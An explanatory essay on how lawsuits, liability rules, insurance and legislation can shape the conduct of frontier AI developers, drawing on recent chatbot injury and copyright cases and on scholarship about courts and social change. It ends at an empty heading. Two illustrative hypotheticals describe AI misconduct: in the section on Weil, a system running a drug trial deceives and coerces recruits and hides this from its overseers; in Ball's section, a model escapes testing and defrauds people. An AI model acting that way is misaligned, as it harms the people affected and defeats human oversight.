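# Strategic litigation as a lever on frontier AI development

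## What strategic litigation is and how a civil suit works

Strategic litigation is the use of lawsuits to change conduct, law or policy beyond the dispute between the parties. Systemic Justice, an organization that works on such cases, lists impact litigation, test-case litigation and public interest litigation among the other names for it. American civil rights lawyers used it against segregated schools, and state governments used it against cigarette makers. In the 2020s plaintiffs began to sue frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so these plaintiffs rely on much older law about defective products, deceptive advertising, copyright, charities and pollution.

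A suit is strategic because of its purpose. *Strategic litigation*, a glossary entry from the Berlin human rights organization ECCHR, defines that purpose as broad social change beyond the individual case. The *Litigation* page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, lists public opinion as a target alongside law and policy.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a clear AI example. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character.AI's users talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia had a claim of her own, for the loss of her son, but her lawyers came from two organizations that exist to take on technology companies, and a nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology, advised them. The Center's *Policy in Action* describes this case and a later one against OpenAI as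 attempts to set precedents for how the legal system regulates AI broadly.

Book authors brought a class action against Anthropic, seeking payment for books the company had used to train its Claude models. They got a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest reported recovery in an AI copyright case according to Edelson PC (2026), one of the law firms involved. Although this looks like an ordinary dispute between owners and a company that used their property, it also affects every other developer that trained on books without permission, since each now has a settlement figure to plan around.

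The Open Society Justice Initiative (2018) reviewed human rights cases from around the world and concluded that a case can acquire strategic value later. A campaigner who had no part in a commercial lawsuit can still use the ruling or the documents that came out of it.

### From complaint to appeal

A US civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what the defendant did, which laws that broke and what the court should order. Nobody has proved anything yet, so the pressure on the defendant comes mostly from publicity, which can be considerable. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* of Garcia's case, media outlets had covered it more than 150 times by June 2025.

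The defendant then answers the allegations or, in most large cases, first files a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes for the moment that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law offers any remedy for them. The grounds for dismissal listed by U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, include a complaint that states no claim the law recognizes and a plaintiff who lacks standing, the legal right to bring the claim (in federal court this requires an actual or imminent injury). The judge in Garcia's case denied the motion on May 21, 2025, seven months after Garcia sued. A denial is usually the first ruling with serious consequences for a defendant, which until then has paid only for some briefs and now faces full discovery.

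In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and testify under oath. It tends to be the longest and most expensive stage, and the most dangerous for a company with embarrassing internal messages. Lawyers preparing eight injury suits over ChatGPT expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of records. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein ordered the company in January 2026 to produce a sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, more than two years after the *New York Times* filed its suit.

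After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, which the judge may grant when no material fact is in dispute. Many defendants settle if they lose at this stage, because the case will otherwise go to a jury. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that her account is more likely true than not. If she wins, the remedy may be damages, an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), or both. Strategic plaintiffs often care more about the injunction. The loser can then appeal. Appeals matter to anyone trying to change an industry because an appeals court's ruling binds the lower courts in its territory, while a trial judge's ruling binds only the parties.

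Most suits never get that far. The parties can settle at any time, even after a verdict, and a settlement does not usually establish who was right, according to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*. The companies Garcia sued settled with her family in January 2026, as Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* reports, about 15 months after she sued and before any jury heard the evidence. The client decides whether to settle, even if her lawyers or their allies were hoping for a precedent.

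As a rough guide for a large contested case, a ruling on the motion to dismiss takes six months to a year, discovery one to two years or more, summary judgment several months, and an appeal another year or more. The official figures measure only the time from filing to the end of a case. According to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, federal courts closed 355,243 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, with a median time of 15.6 months. Only 1,462 of them, about one in 240, ended in a trial, with a median of 30.7 months. In the Southern District of New York, where Judge Stein sits, the median for trials was 51.7 months. In four years a frontier developer will have replaced the model in dispute several times, so an order that covers only that model would have little effect by then.

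### How courts group similar cases

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. If the judge certifies the class, the outcome generally binds every member who does not opt out. Class actions work well for thousands of authors whose books went into the same training set, but badly for deaths and mental breakdowns, because each person's history differs and a jury has to consider it separately.

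Multidistrict litigation keeps suits separate but puts them before one judge. A panel of federal judges transfers cases from different districts to a single court, which handles discovery and pretrial motions for all of them. A case that is not resolved before trial normally goes back to its original court to be tried. Judge Stein handles 16 copyright suits this way.

California has a similar procedure for its state courts, the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked the state to coordinate eight suits over injuries and deaths that they blame on GPT-4o, then a version of ChatGPT. One was *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had filed that August after his suicide. The statutory test is whether having one judge hear all the cases would promote "the ends of justice", given how much they have in common, how far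 each has advanced, the risk of contradictory rulings and the prospects for settlement. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, which covered 12 cases.

OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines, who had sued first, opposed it, probably because it would delay their case. Until a coordination judge took over, Murphy's order stayed all 12 cases and barred discovery motions and further disputes over the complaints, so the Raines had to wait for the other plaintiffs. The lawyers who wanted coordination had settlement in mind. In their experience, mass injury cases almost always settle only after a court has grouped them.

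Before a settlement, both sides need some idea of what the cases are worth. They get it from bellwether trials, which are early trials of one or a few cases out of many. The suits over social media and children's mental health, which are several years ahead of the chatbot cases, are an example. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices, a verdict celebrated by Tech Justice Law, which published *Ensuring AI Safety*. Thousands of suits remained. According to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*, the plaintiffs' attorney wanted to merge the next two trials that August, while Meta's attorney called them "fundamentally different cases". The dispute mattered because each verdict affects how much the remaining cases are worth.

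### Who sues, and why

Injured users and their families sue for damages and often for changes to the product. Authors, artists, publishers and music companies want payment for the use of their work in training, or an end to that use. Founders and donors can also sue, as Elon Musk did when he accused OpenAI, which he co-founded and gave money to early on, of abandoning its charitable mission. Shareholders sue when they think executives misled them about what a company's AI could do or what risks it carried. Rivals sue over trade secrets and monopoly, and people who live near data centers sue over exhaust, noise, water and permits.

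Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue in the public interest without having suffered an injury themselves. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had presented unsafe products as safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight filed separately but used the same counsel and large identical passages. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts now have much the same claims before them. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against the company on October 13 and 14, four of them through the legal group that had represented Garcia.

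### The organizations behind the cases, and their money

That group is Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organization that applies old doctrines such as product liability and deceptive trade practices to software. By October 2026, it and its co-counsel had filed 16 complaints against OpenAI in California. It often works with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 that focused on Instagram and its competitors before turning to chatbots.

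The Center for Humane Technology supports lawsuits but does not represent anyone in them. In Garcia's case, its staff taught the lawyers how Character.AI's product worked and researched the psychological risks of its design. The Center's *Litigation Case Study* of the OpenAI suit recounts that for the Raines, staff also ran much of the publicity and later used the family's story in lobbying for AI legislation. An ordinary injury lawyer has little use for a policy department, so a suit that involves one is probably strategic.

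Edelson PC, which represents the Raines, is a commercial firm that works on contingency, meaning clients pay nothing unless they win and the firm then takes a share. In April 2026 it also filed seven suits for families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and told no one. The firm says it has advised California's governor and lawmakers on AI safety legislation, which suggests that a firm can pursue both profit and policy goals.

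Contingency fees strongly affect which suits are filed. Harris, a researcher with a background in British philanthropy and digital rights, interviewed six people in November 2025 who work on cases against large technology companies in Europe. A single European case can cost from several hundred thousand to more than a million euros before appeals. Commercial funders, who invest in lawsuits for a share of the winnings, look for cases likely to bring damages in the tens of millions. Lawyers on contingency may put money ahead of the principle at stake, crowdfunding raises too little, and grants provide fixed sums for fixed periods, though nobody knows how long a case will last. Almost all the interviewees had dropped a case for lack of money.

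Six interviews is a small sample, and one of the big risks in Europe, having to pay the winner's legal costs, is mostly absent in the United States. But American grants are still small. The Impact Fund has given $10 million for litigation expenses in 800 cases over 33 years. That averages $12,500 a case, which would cover little of the cost of a lawsuit with 60 witnesses. Injury and copyright suits can pay for themselves out of damages, but a suit that seeks only an order to test a model more carefully has to be funded by donations.

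### The size and mix of the docket

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) counted AI disputes in US federal court opinions, the written decisions in which judges explain their rulings. They searched the government's public archive up to April 25, 2026, found 727 opinions with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, and discarded 168 in which AI was not central. Of the remaining 559 opinions, 217 concerned the use of AI in court proceedings, typically a filing written by a chatbot, and 342 concerned AI outside court proceedings.

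| Subject | Opinions | Share of 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% | Authors against Meta, over books used to train its Llama model |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 25% | Federal Trade Commission against Click Profit, over false claims about AI |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% | A user against Bumble, over face scans without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 11% | Plaintiffs against Norfolk Southern, over AI monitoring of railway tracks |
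| Discrimination and equity | 22 | 6% | A job applicant against Workday, over age bias in hiring software |
| Competition | 18 | 5% | Plaintiffs against Meta, over alleged monopolization |

Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the 342 AI opinions, corporations in 138, investors in 23, and government bodies in 21. Corporations were the defendants in 265. The number of AI opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but only 44 of the 342 involved generative AI, the kind that frontier developers sell, and 25 of those 44 date from 2025.

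The sorting seems sound. Yu and Hutson had GPT-5 classify most of the opinions, and when people checked 50 of them, agreement on subject was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The bigger problem is that opinions are an uneven measure of lawsuits, since a suit that settles early may produce none and a hard-fought one several. The archive also holds no state cases, so it omits the coordinated ChatGPT suits in California and the nine suits by attorneys general. As a result, the table understates injury and consumer protection claims against frontier developers in particular. A tracker that the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) runs with Tech Justice Law and Georgetown University includes some state and foreign cases. Its makers report hundreds of lawsuits against technology companies, but these cover antitrust and social media as well as AI.

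One gap in the federal opinions is harder to attribute to the method. Yu and Hutson started from a list of AI policy problems by the legal scholar Ryan Calo and found no litigation under "safety and certification". Yet failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the events in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-misses. Their explanation is that a negligence claim normally requires harm that has already happened to an identifiable person, so a near-miss rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

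## How a lawsuit can change what a company does

Lawsuits affect safety mostly because a company that expects to pay for the injuries its models cause has a reason to prevent some of them. A suit can also end in a court order, expose internal documents, produce a settlement with conditions, raise the cost of insurance or prompt legislators to act.

### Expected damages

In most injury suits the plaintiff has to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Courts consider factors such as how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome a safeguard would have been, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. Judge Learned Hand turned these into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost B is less than PL, where P is the probability of the accident it would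 prevent and L is the loss that accident would cause. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, PL becomes the reduction in expected loss.

Juries don't usually do this arithmetic, but it explains why economists like liability. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it negligently causes will take every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

That reasoning fails if the company cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986: a firm ignores the part of a loss that exceeds its assets, because it cannot lose more than it owns. The reasoning also fails if injured people don't sue or don't win, which is known as underenforcement. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn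 that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was.

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society $500 million a year in expectation, ten times its cost. But suppose plaintiffs would win only 30% of the time and could collect at most $20 billion. The company's expected bill for a disaster is then $6 billion, the precaution saves it 0.5% of that, or $30 million, and it declines. It takes both problems together to produce this result:

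| Plaintiffs' chance of winning | Most they can collect | Company's yearly saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| 30% | $100 billion | $150 million | Yes |
| 100% | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| 30% | $20 billion | $30 million | No |

With the $20 billion ceiling in place, the company would buy the precaution if plaintiffs won more than half the time. So a legal change that made these suits easier to win could lead the company to buy the precaution, even though the company still could not pay for the disaster.

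In the example, the precaution doesn't affect who wins. Under a negligence rule it should, since a careful company has a defense. If the precaution cleared the company entirely, it would save the whole expected bill of $60 million (1% of $6 billion), and the company would buy it. Partly for this reason, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability (liability regardless of care) for catastrophes. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that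 the company had been careful. This argument depends on jurors giving credit for care after a trillion-dollar disaster, which seems optimistic. Ramakrishnan also warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

### Weil's punitive damages for near-catastrophes

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because nobody could collect damages afterwards. When a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster the company had risked.

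His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. A large developer can pay $2 billion, and Anthropic's book settlement was not much smaller.

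Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but they have less power over the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which is 200 to 1 in his example. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution.

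The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. But a jury would need a specific figure, while a regulator can act on a rough ranking of dangers. The award in the example may also be too low. If only one such deployment in ten led to a judgment, the company would expect to pay an average of $200 million per deployment, and a court would have to multiply the award by ten to make it pay for the full risk.

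The most serious difficulty is that the scheme needs small accidents to come before large ones. Weil accepts that it works badly if developers can be confident of avoiding the small ones. An objection raised in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* was that developers might even prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. The answer given there was to make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, which the jury would also have to estimate.

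Weil would rather have legislatures set these rules than wait for courts to develop them. He also favors strict liability, on the grounds that negligence law only rewards companies for taking established precautions, while a company that pays for every accident has a reason to invent better ones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a summary of a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The bill would also bar forced arbitration and void contracts that make others cover a developer's liability.

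### Court orders, documents and settlements

An injunction works even against a company that could easily afford damages. A court can grant a preliminary injunction long before a trial, but the plaintiff must show that she will probably win and that money could not repair the harm she would suffer in the meantime. The order must be specific, so a judge can far more easily tell a company to stop offering a feature to minors than to "test adequately". Someone also has to check that the company complies.

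Discovery can hurt a rich company too. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, by the BakerHostetler lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), plaintiffs in an AI suit have the company's internal design deliberations, test data and early drafts of safety language by summary judgment. At trial they tell jurors that the company "chose speed to market over safety". The complaints against OpenAI already make this argument. As Ramakrishnan recounts, they allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. He also cites studies in which reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the financial cost did, and evidence that private lawsuits helped to start car recalls.

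A lawsuit won't make a company's internal documents public if the company settles before handing them over or a judge keeps them confidential. Strict liability would also make disclosure less likely, because plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault have less reason to seek evidence of it. A company that fears discovery may also avoid writing down, or even investigating, what could go wrong.

A settlement can include terms that a judge could not have imposed after trial, such as outside audits. But a family may reasonably prefer money and privacy, and a company may pay extra to avoid a precedent. Four related suits against Character.AI settled along with Garcia's, so none of the five produced a verdict. Any promises about the product are much easier to enforce if the parties make the settlement a consent judgment, because a court can punish the company for breaking it.

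### Insurance and financing costs

In theory, insurance makes developers pay for the risk of a future lawsuit every year, through their premiums. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers often act as private quasi-regulators and could charge careless developers more, though this depends on how well insurers can monitor them.

In 2026 many insurers were withdrawing instead. In July they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most business clients had not checked whether they still had cover. Exclusions do little for safety directly, because businesses lose cover even if they use AI carefully. They may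 still push costs back to developers if uninsured customers insist that developers cover their losses.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how these costs reach a developer. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. The company also disclosed that insuring its directors and officers was getting more expensive and that insurance had not fully paid for its settlement with the book authors. It warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic still filed, so investors' worries about liability were evidently tolerable.

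Insurers' retreat from AI complicates Weil's proposal that the law require more insurance as models become more dangerous. Weil accepts that if nobody will sell the policy, only developers with enough capital to insure themselves could deploy. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses keep adopting the technology.

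### Pressure on legislators

Lawsuits can lead to new laws long before a court reaches a verdict. In 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, California gave people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. It also barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. Ramakrishnan lists related proposals in Michigan, Florida and Congress, and observes that legislators mostly had harms like chatbot-related suicides in mind. The suits were probably only one cause, since the deaths and the press coverage also put pressure on legislators.

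Legislators tend to address the specific injury that prompted them to act, so a wave of suicide cases is more likely to produce rules for companion chatbots than rules about bioweapons. They can also side with the defendants, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did by capping the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) opposed federal proposals made that year for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

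### Can courts set safety standards?

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that tort law (the law of wrongful injury) is a bad way to govern frontier development. Few cases reach a verdict, so courts set few precedents. When cases do go to trial, judges and juries with no particular expertise decide technical questions, and similar injuries can bring very different awards. Lawyers also go after the richest defendant. Ball cites Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business caused harm with it, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. He also argues that one bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China.

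His main concern is misuse by customers. He thinks developers of general-purpose AI should be treated like the phone company, which nobody can sue because a swindler used a telephone. But he accepts that a developer should be liable when its own model escapes from testing and defrauds people.

The defenders mainly argue that negligence law already applies. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to people whose bodies or property they foreseeably endanger, so nobody has to wait for Congress to act. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so when most developers adopt a safeguard, the others take a legal risk by going without it. An industry can't protect itself by having low standards, either. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about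 a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

So far Ball is right that final decisions come slowly. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Yet none of the chatbot injury suits had gone to trial when The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* covered them, so no jury had decided how much testing a careful developer must do. Companies respond to the threat of long litigation as well as to verdicts, but they can learn little from a threat about which precautions would be enough.

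Ball's best-known example about expertise is weaker than it looks. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a California jury that awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered it an unlikely carcinogen. Appeals cut the award to $21 million. Ball also lists the World Health Organization among the bodies that disagreed with the jury, but its cancer research agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

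Still, finding experts for AI cases is a problem. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work at the frontier developers, may still own shares in them and need their permission to examine models. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury just by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a suicide. That would help Garcia or the Raines, but not a court deciding how much screening for bioweapons knowledge is reasonable.

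Negligence law needs no new statute to cover physical injury and property damage, but it might need one for other kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a developer's careless work leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer usually couldn't recover damages under existing negligence law, because the duty of care covers purely financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Courts could extend that duty, but this takes time and might happen in only some states.

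Companies also cannot be sure that following best practice will protect them in court, since compliance is only evidence of care and a jury can find it insufficient. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball considers a compromise that would shield companies from liability if they meet agreed best practices. This would give them the certainty he wants. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields reduce the incentive to do more than the standard requires, and could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still young.

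The two sides have similar views on preventing catastrophes. Ball thinks liability alone only weakly encourages companies to guard against them, and he proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that volunteer for oversight. Ramakrishnan wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work. Under either proposal, someone would inspect the developer before an accident, which a court hearing an injury claim is poorly placed to do.

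## What research says about courts and social change

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether lawsuits can change a society. Most of their evidence comes from civil rights campaigns, not suits against companies. Much of the argument is about *The Hollow Hope*, in which Rosenberg (1991) concluded that American courts are too weak to produce significant social reform except under rare conditions. For the third edition, in 2023, he examined newer evidence, including the resegregation of public schools and the legal victories for same-sex marriage, and kept his conclusion.

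### Rosenberg's constraints and the evidence from schools

In Rosenberg's theory, courts face three constraints. Constitutional rights are limited, so many reforms can't be framed as claims a judge could accept. Judges are also less independent than they look, because politicians appoint them and can pass laws to undo their rulings. Courts have no money or police of their own, so they depend on others to carry out their orders.

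Reformers can sometimes overcome all three. They need ample precedent, support from many members of Congress and from the executive, and either some public support or little public opposition. They also need at least one of four aids to implementation: rewards for complying, penalties for refusing, a market that can deliver the change, or officials who already want to act and can use the ruling as cover. A market helped implement *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, because doctors could open private clinics wherever there was demand.

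Rosenberg's best-known evidence concerns *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional in 1954. A year later, in *Brown II*, the Court told lower courts to end segregation "with all deliberate speed". *Tilting at Windmills* (Rosenberg, 2006) reports that in 1963–64 only 1.2% of Black children in the eleven Southern states attended school with whites. By 1972–73 the figure was over 91%.

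He gives most of the credit to Congress. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the government withdraw federal money from programs that discriminated, and a 1965 education act gave poor Southern districts much more federal money, which they could lose if they discriminated. Federal funds made up between 4.6% and 11.1% of Southern states' school budgets in 1963–64, and between 12% and 27.8% eight years later.

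The timing of desegregation doesn't fully separate the effect of Congress from that of the courts. Rosenberg himself dates most of it to 1968–72, when the Supreme Court also stopped tolerating delay and approved busing. He answers that forceful rulings had achieved little without political support. In 1958 all nine justices signed an opinion ordering Little Rock, Arkansas, to continue desegregating, but five years later 69 of the 7,700 students at its formerly white junior and senior high schools were Black.

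Voting rights support his argument better, because the suits and the later law had the same aim. The Justice Department brought 36 suits across 100 Southern counties, yet Black registration there rose only from about 5% in 1956 to 8.3% in 1963. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let federal officials bypass state officials, and the number of registered Black voters in the South soon rose by 45%.

Landsberg reached a more hopeful view in *Enforcing Desegregation* (2014) after looking more closely at one Alabama county. In January 1963, when no school in Alabama had both Black and white students, the parents of 16 Black children sued the Macon County school board. That August, Judge Frank Johnson ordered the county to desegregate, almost a year before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. He made the United States a party to the case, which brought in Justice Department lawyers to check how the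 board treated Black applicants. After Governor George Wallace interfered, the suit grew to cover the whole state.

Landsberg shows that a determined judge could start the process without Congress. But the judge, Johnson, did it by recruiting the executive branch, which is close to what Rosenberg argues a court has to do.

Rosenberg's thesis also covers fewer lawsuits than its reputation suggests. It concerns significant social reform, which he defines as spreading basic goods, such as rights, political power and income, to large groups across the country. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, he readily accepts that suits over asbestos, cars and tobacco affected the availability, price and safety of products in America. An injury suit over a chatbot is much closer to those cases than to *Brown*. The theory is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the courts to slow frontier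 development nationwide while Congress and the president oppose a slowdown.

### McCann's reply

Long before Rosenberg, the political scientist Stuart Scheingold warned against overconfidence in courts in *The Politics of Rights* (1974). He described a "myth of rights", the belief that a lawsuit will get a right declared, that courts will then make sure people enjoy it, and that this amounts to real change. But he thought activists could use the myth. People who come to see a grievance as a violation of their rights may join a union or a protest, whatever the judge decides. Researchers call this legal mobilization, the use of legal claims by movements and groups as one of their tools for social change.

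In *Rights at Work* (1994), McCann studied the campaign for pay equity, whose supporters wanted employers to pay mostly female jobs as much as mostly male jobs that needed comparable skill and education. He chose 28 local campaigns that differed in how much they used litigation, and interviewed more than 140 activists. He concluded that even where courts provided no remedy, lawsuits gave people a way to understand their pay as unjust and to argue for raises.

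According to a scholarly review carried by Barnes & Noble, organizations used early court victories to convince women that change was possible, and many joined unions. The threat of a ruling then made employers readier to negotiate. By the review's account, lawsuits helped least once employers had agreed to act, because the next step was to compare jobs, and employers were better equipped for technical arguments about job evaluation. Unions did best when they insisted on taking part. Plaintiffs who win a promise of safer AI models would have a similar problem, since the developer knows far more about its models than they do.

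In the most famous pay-equity case, the union lost on appeal but still won a settlement. In 1983 a federal judge ordered Washington State to raise the pay of more than 15,000 workers in mostly female jobs and to give them back pay. An appeals court reversed the order in September 1985. On the last day of that year, the state and the union reached a settlement worth about $482 million for 34,000 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Comparable Worth' Case Settlement OKd* (1986).

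The legislature had appointed a task force to negotiate and set aside $41.6 million before the appeals court ruled against the union, so the case doesn't prove that a losing suit can win concessions. Much of the union's bargaining power came from its earlier victory and from politicians who had already decided to pay something. The workers also got no back pay, which might have come to nearly $1 billion.

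Education Week's *Landmark Comparable-Worth Suit Settled* (1986) reported that opponents of pay equity also called the settlement a victory, because the appeals ruling against comparable worth still stood. The union, in WFSE's *Women's History Month*, credits the case with prompting pay studies and laws elsewhere. But more than 20 states had already done pay studies before the settlement, so the settlement can't have prompted those.

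### What evidence could decide between them

Rosenberg and McCann could both be mostly right, because they ask different questions. Rosenberg asks whether behavior changed across the country, while McCann asks whether suing helped people organize and bargain. They do disagree about whether lawsuits helped produce the political action that Rosenberg credits for change, and whether the same money and effort would have achieved more elsewhere. Rosenberg compares courts to flypaper because they attract reformers and then exhaust them. McCann found that legal tactics in the pay-equity campaigns rarely took resources away from strikes and demonstrations.

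If *Brown* helped to bring about the Civil Rights Act, Rosenberg's figures understate the Court's influence. He looked for indirect effects of this kind in magazine coverage, opinion polls and activists' writings, and found almost none. Simon (1992), in *"The Long Walk Home" to Politics*, accepts the school figures but considers the evidence on indirect effects thin. Polls of Black Southerners in the 1950s were poor, for instance. Senators on both sides of the 1964 debate also brought up *Brown*. Hubert Humphrey, who supported the bill, said it would aid the desegregation that the Court had ordered. These speeches don't show why senators voted as they did, but they're hard to reconcile with the claim that the ruling hardly mattered.

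McCann's interviews have the opposite weakness, because he interviewed activists rather than ordinary members, and people who have given years to a campaign have reasons to believe it worked. The reviewer cites a Minnesota survey in which both union members and workers who had received raises knew surprisingly little about the reform. But elites dominated the campaign there to an unusual degree, so a survey in a city with more participation would have been a fairer test.

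The best way to test McCann's claim about the effect of suing would be to compare similar places with and without lawsuits, but activists choose where to sue. They may pick employers who seem close to giving in, or places where every other method has failed. Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could compare what happened after similar suits that ended differently because they drew different judges. However, that would measure the effect of winning a suit rather than the effect of bringing one.

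An advantage of studying companies is that a developer's internal records may show when and why it decided to change a product. If engineers had scheduled a safeguard before the complaint arrived, the lawsuit probably did little to cause the change.

### Repeat players, money and organization

The law professor Marc Galanter explained in 1974 why the same kinds of parties keep winning in court. A repeat player, such as an insurer or a large company, litigates often, has experienced lawyers ready, and can survive a loss. A one-shotter, such as an injured customer, has a single case that may matter a great deal to her.

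A repeat player can also settle the suits that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win, so over time judges write more of the law in cases that favor it. A grieving family can't be expected to refuse a good offer for the sake of later plaintiffs. McCann, in *Law, Litigation, and the Politics of Social Movements*, agrees that the better-resourced side usually, but not always, wins struggles over social change.

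Organizations can be repeat players for the other side. In *The Rights Revolution*, Epp compared the United States with India, Britain and Canada and concluded that sympathetic judges mattered less than the support structure for litigation: advocacy groups, lawyers, sources of money and government enforcement agencies. Judges can't build a body of law from occasional cases, so someone has to keep bringing them and paying for appeals. Harris's interviewees, for example, dropped European technology cases for lack of money. In the United States, Tech Justice Law brings enough suits against OpenAI to count as a repeat player, but its clients still decide whether to settle.

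In *Making Rights Real*, Epp (2009) studied how organizations respond to liability. Activists and professionals combined the threat of damages with publicity about lawsuits and new ideas about management. Many organizations responded with detailed rules, staff training and closer supervision. The findings are more encouraging for AI litigation than the school cases, because they concern managers who want to avoid being sued. They also suggest that lawsuits work better when a profession has already worked out what a careful organization should do.

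### Winning through losing

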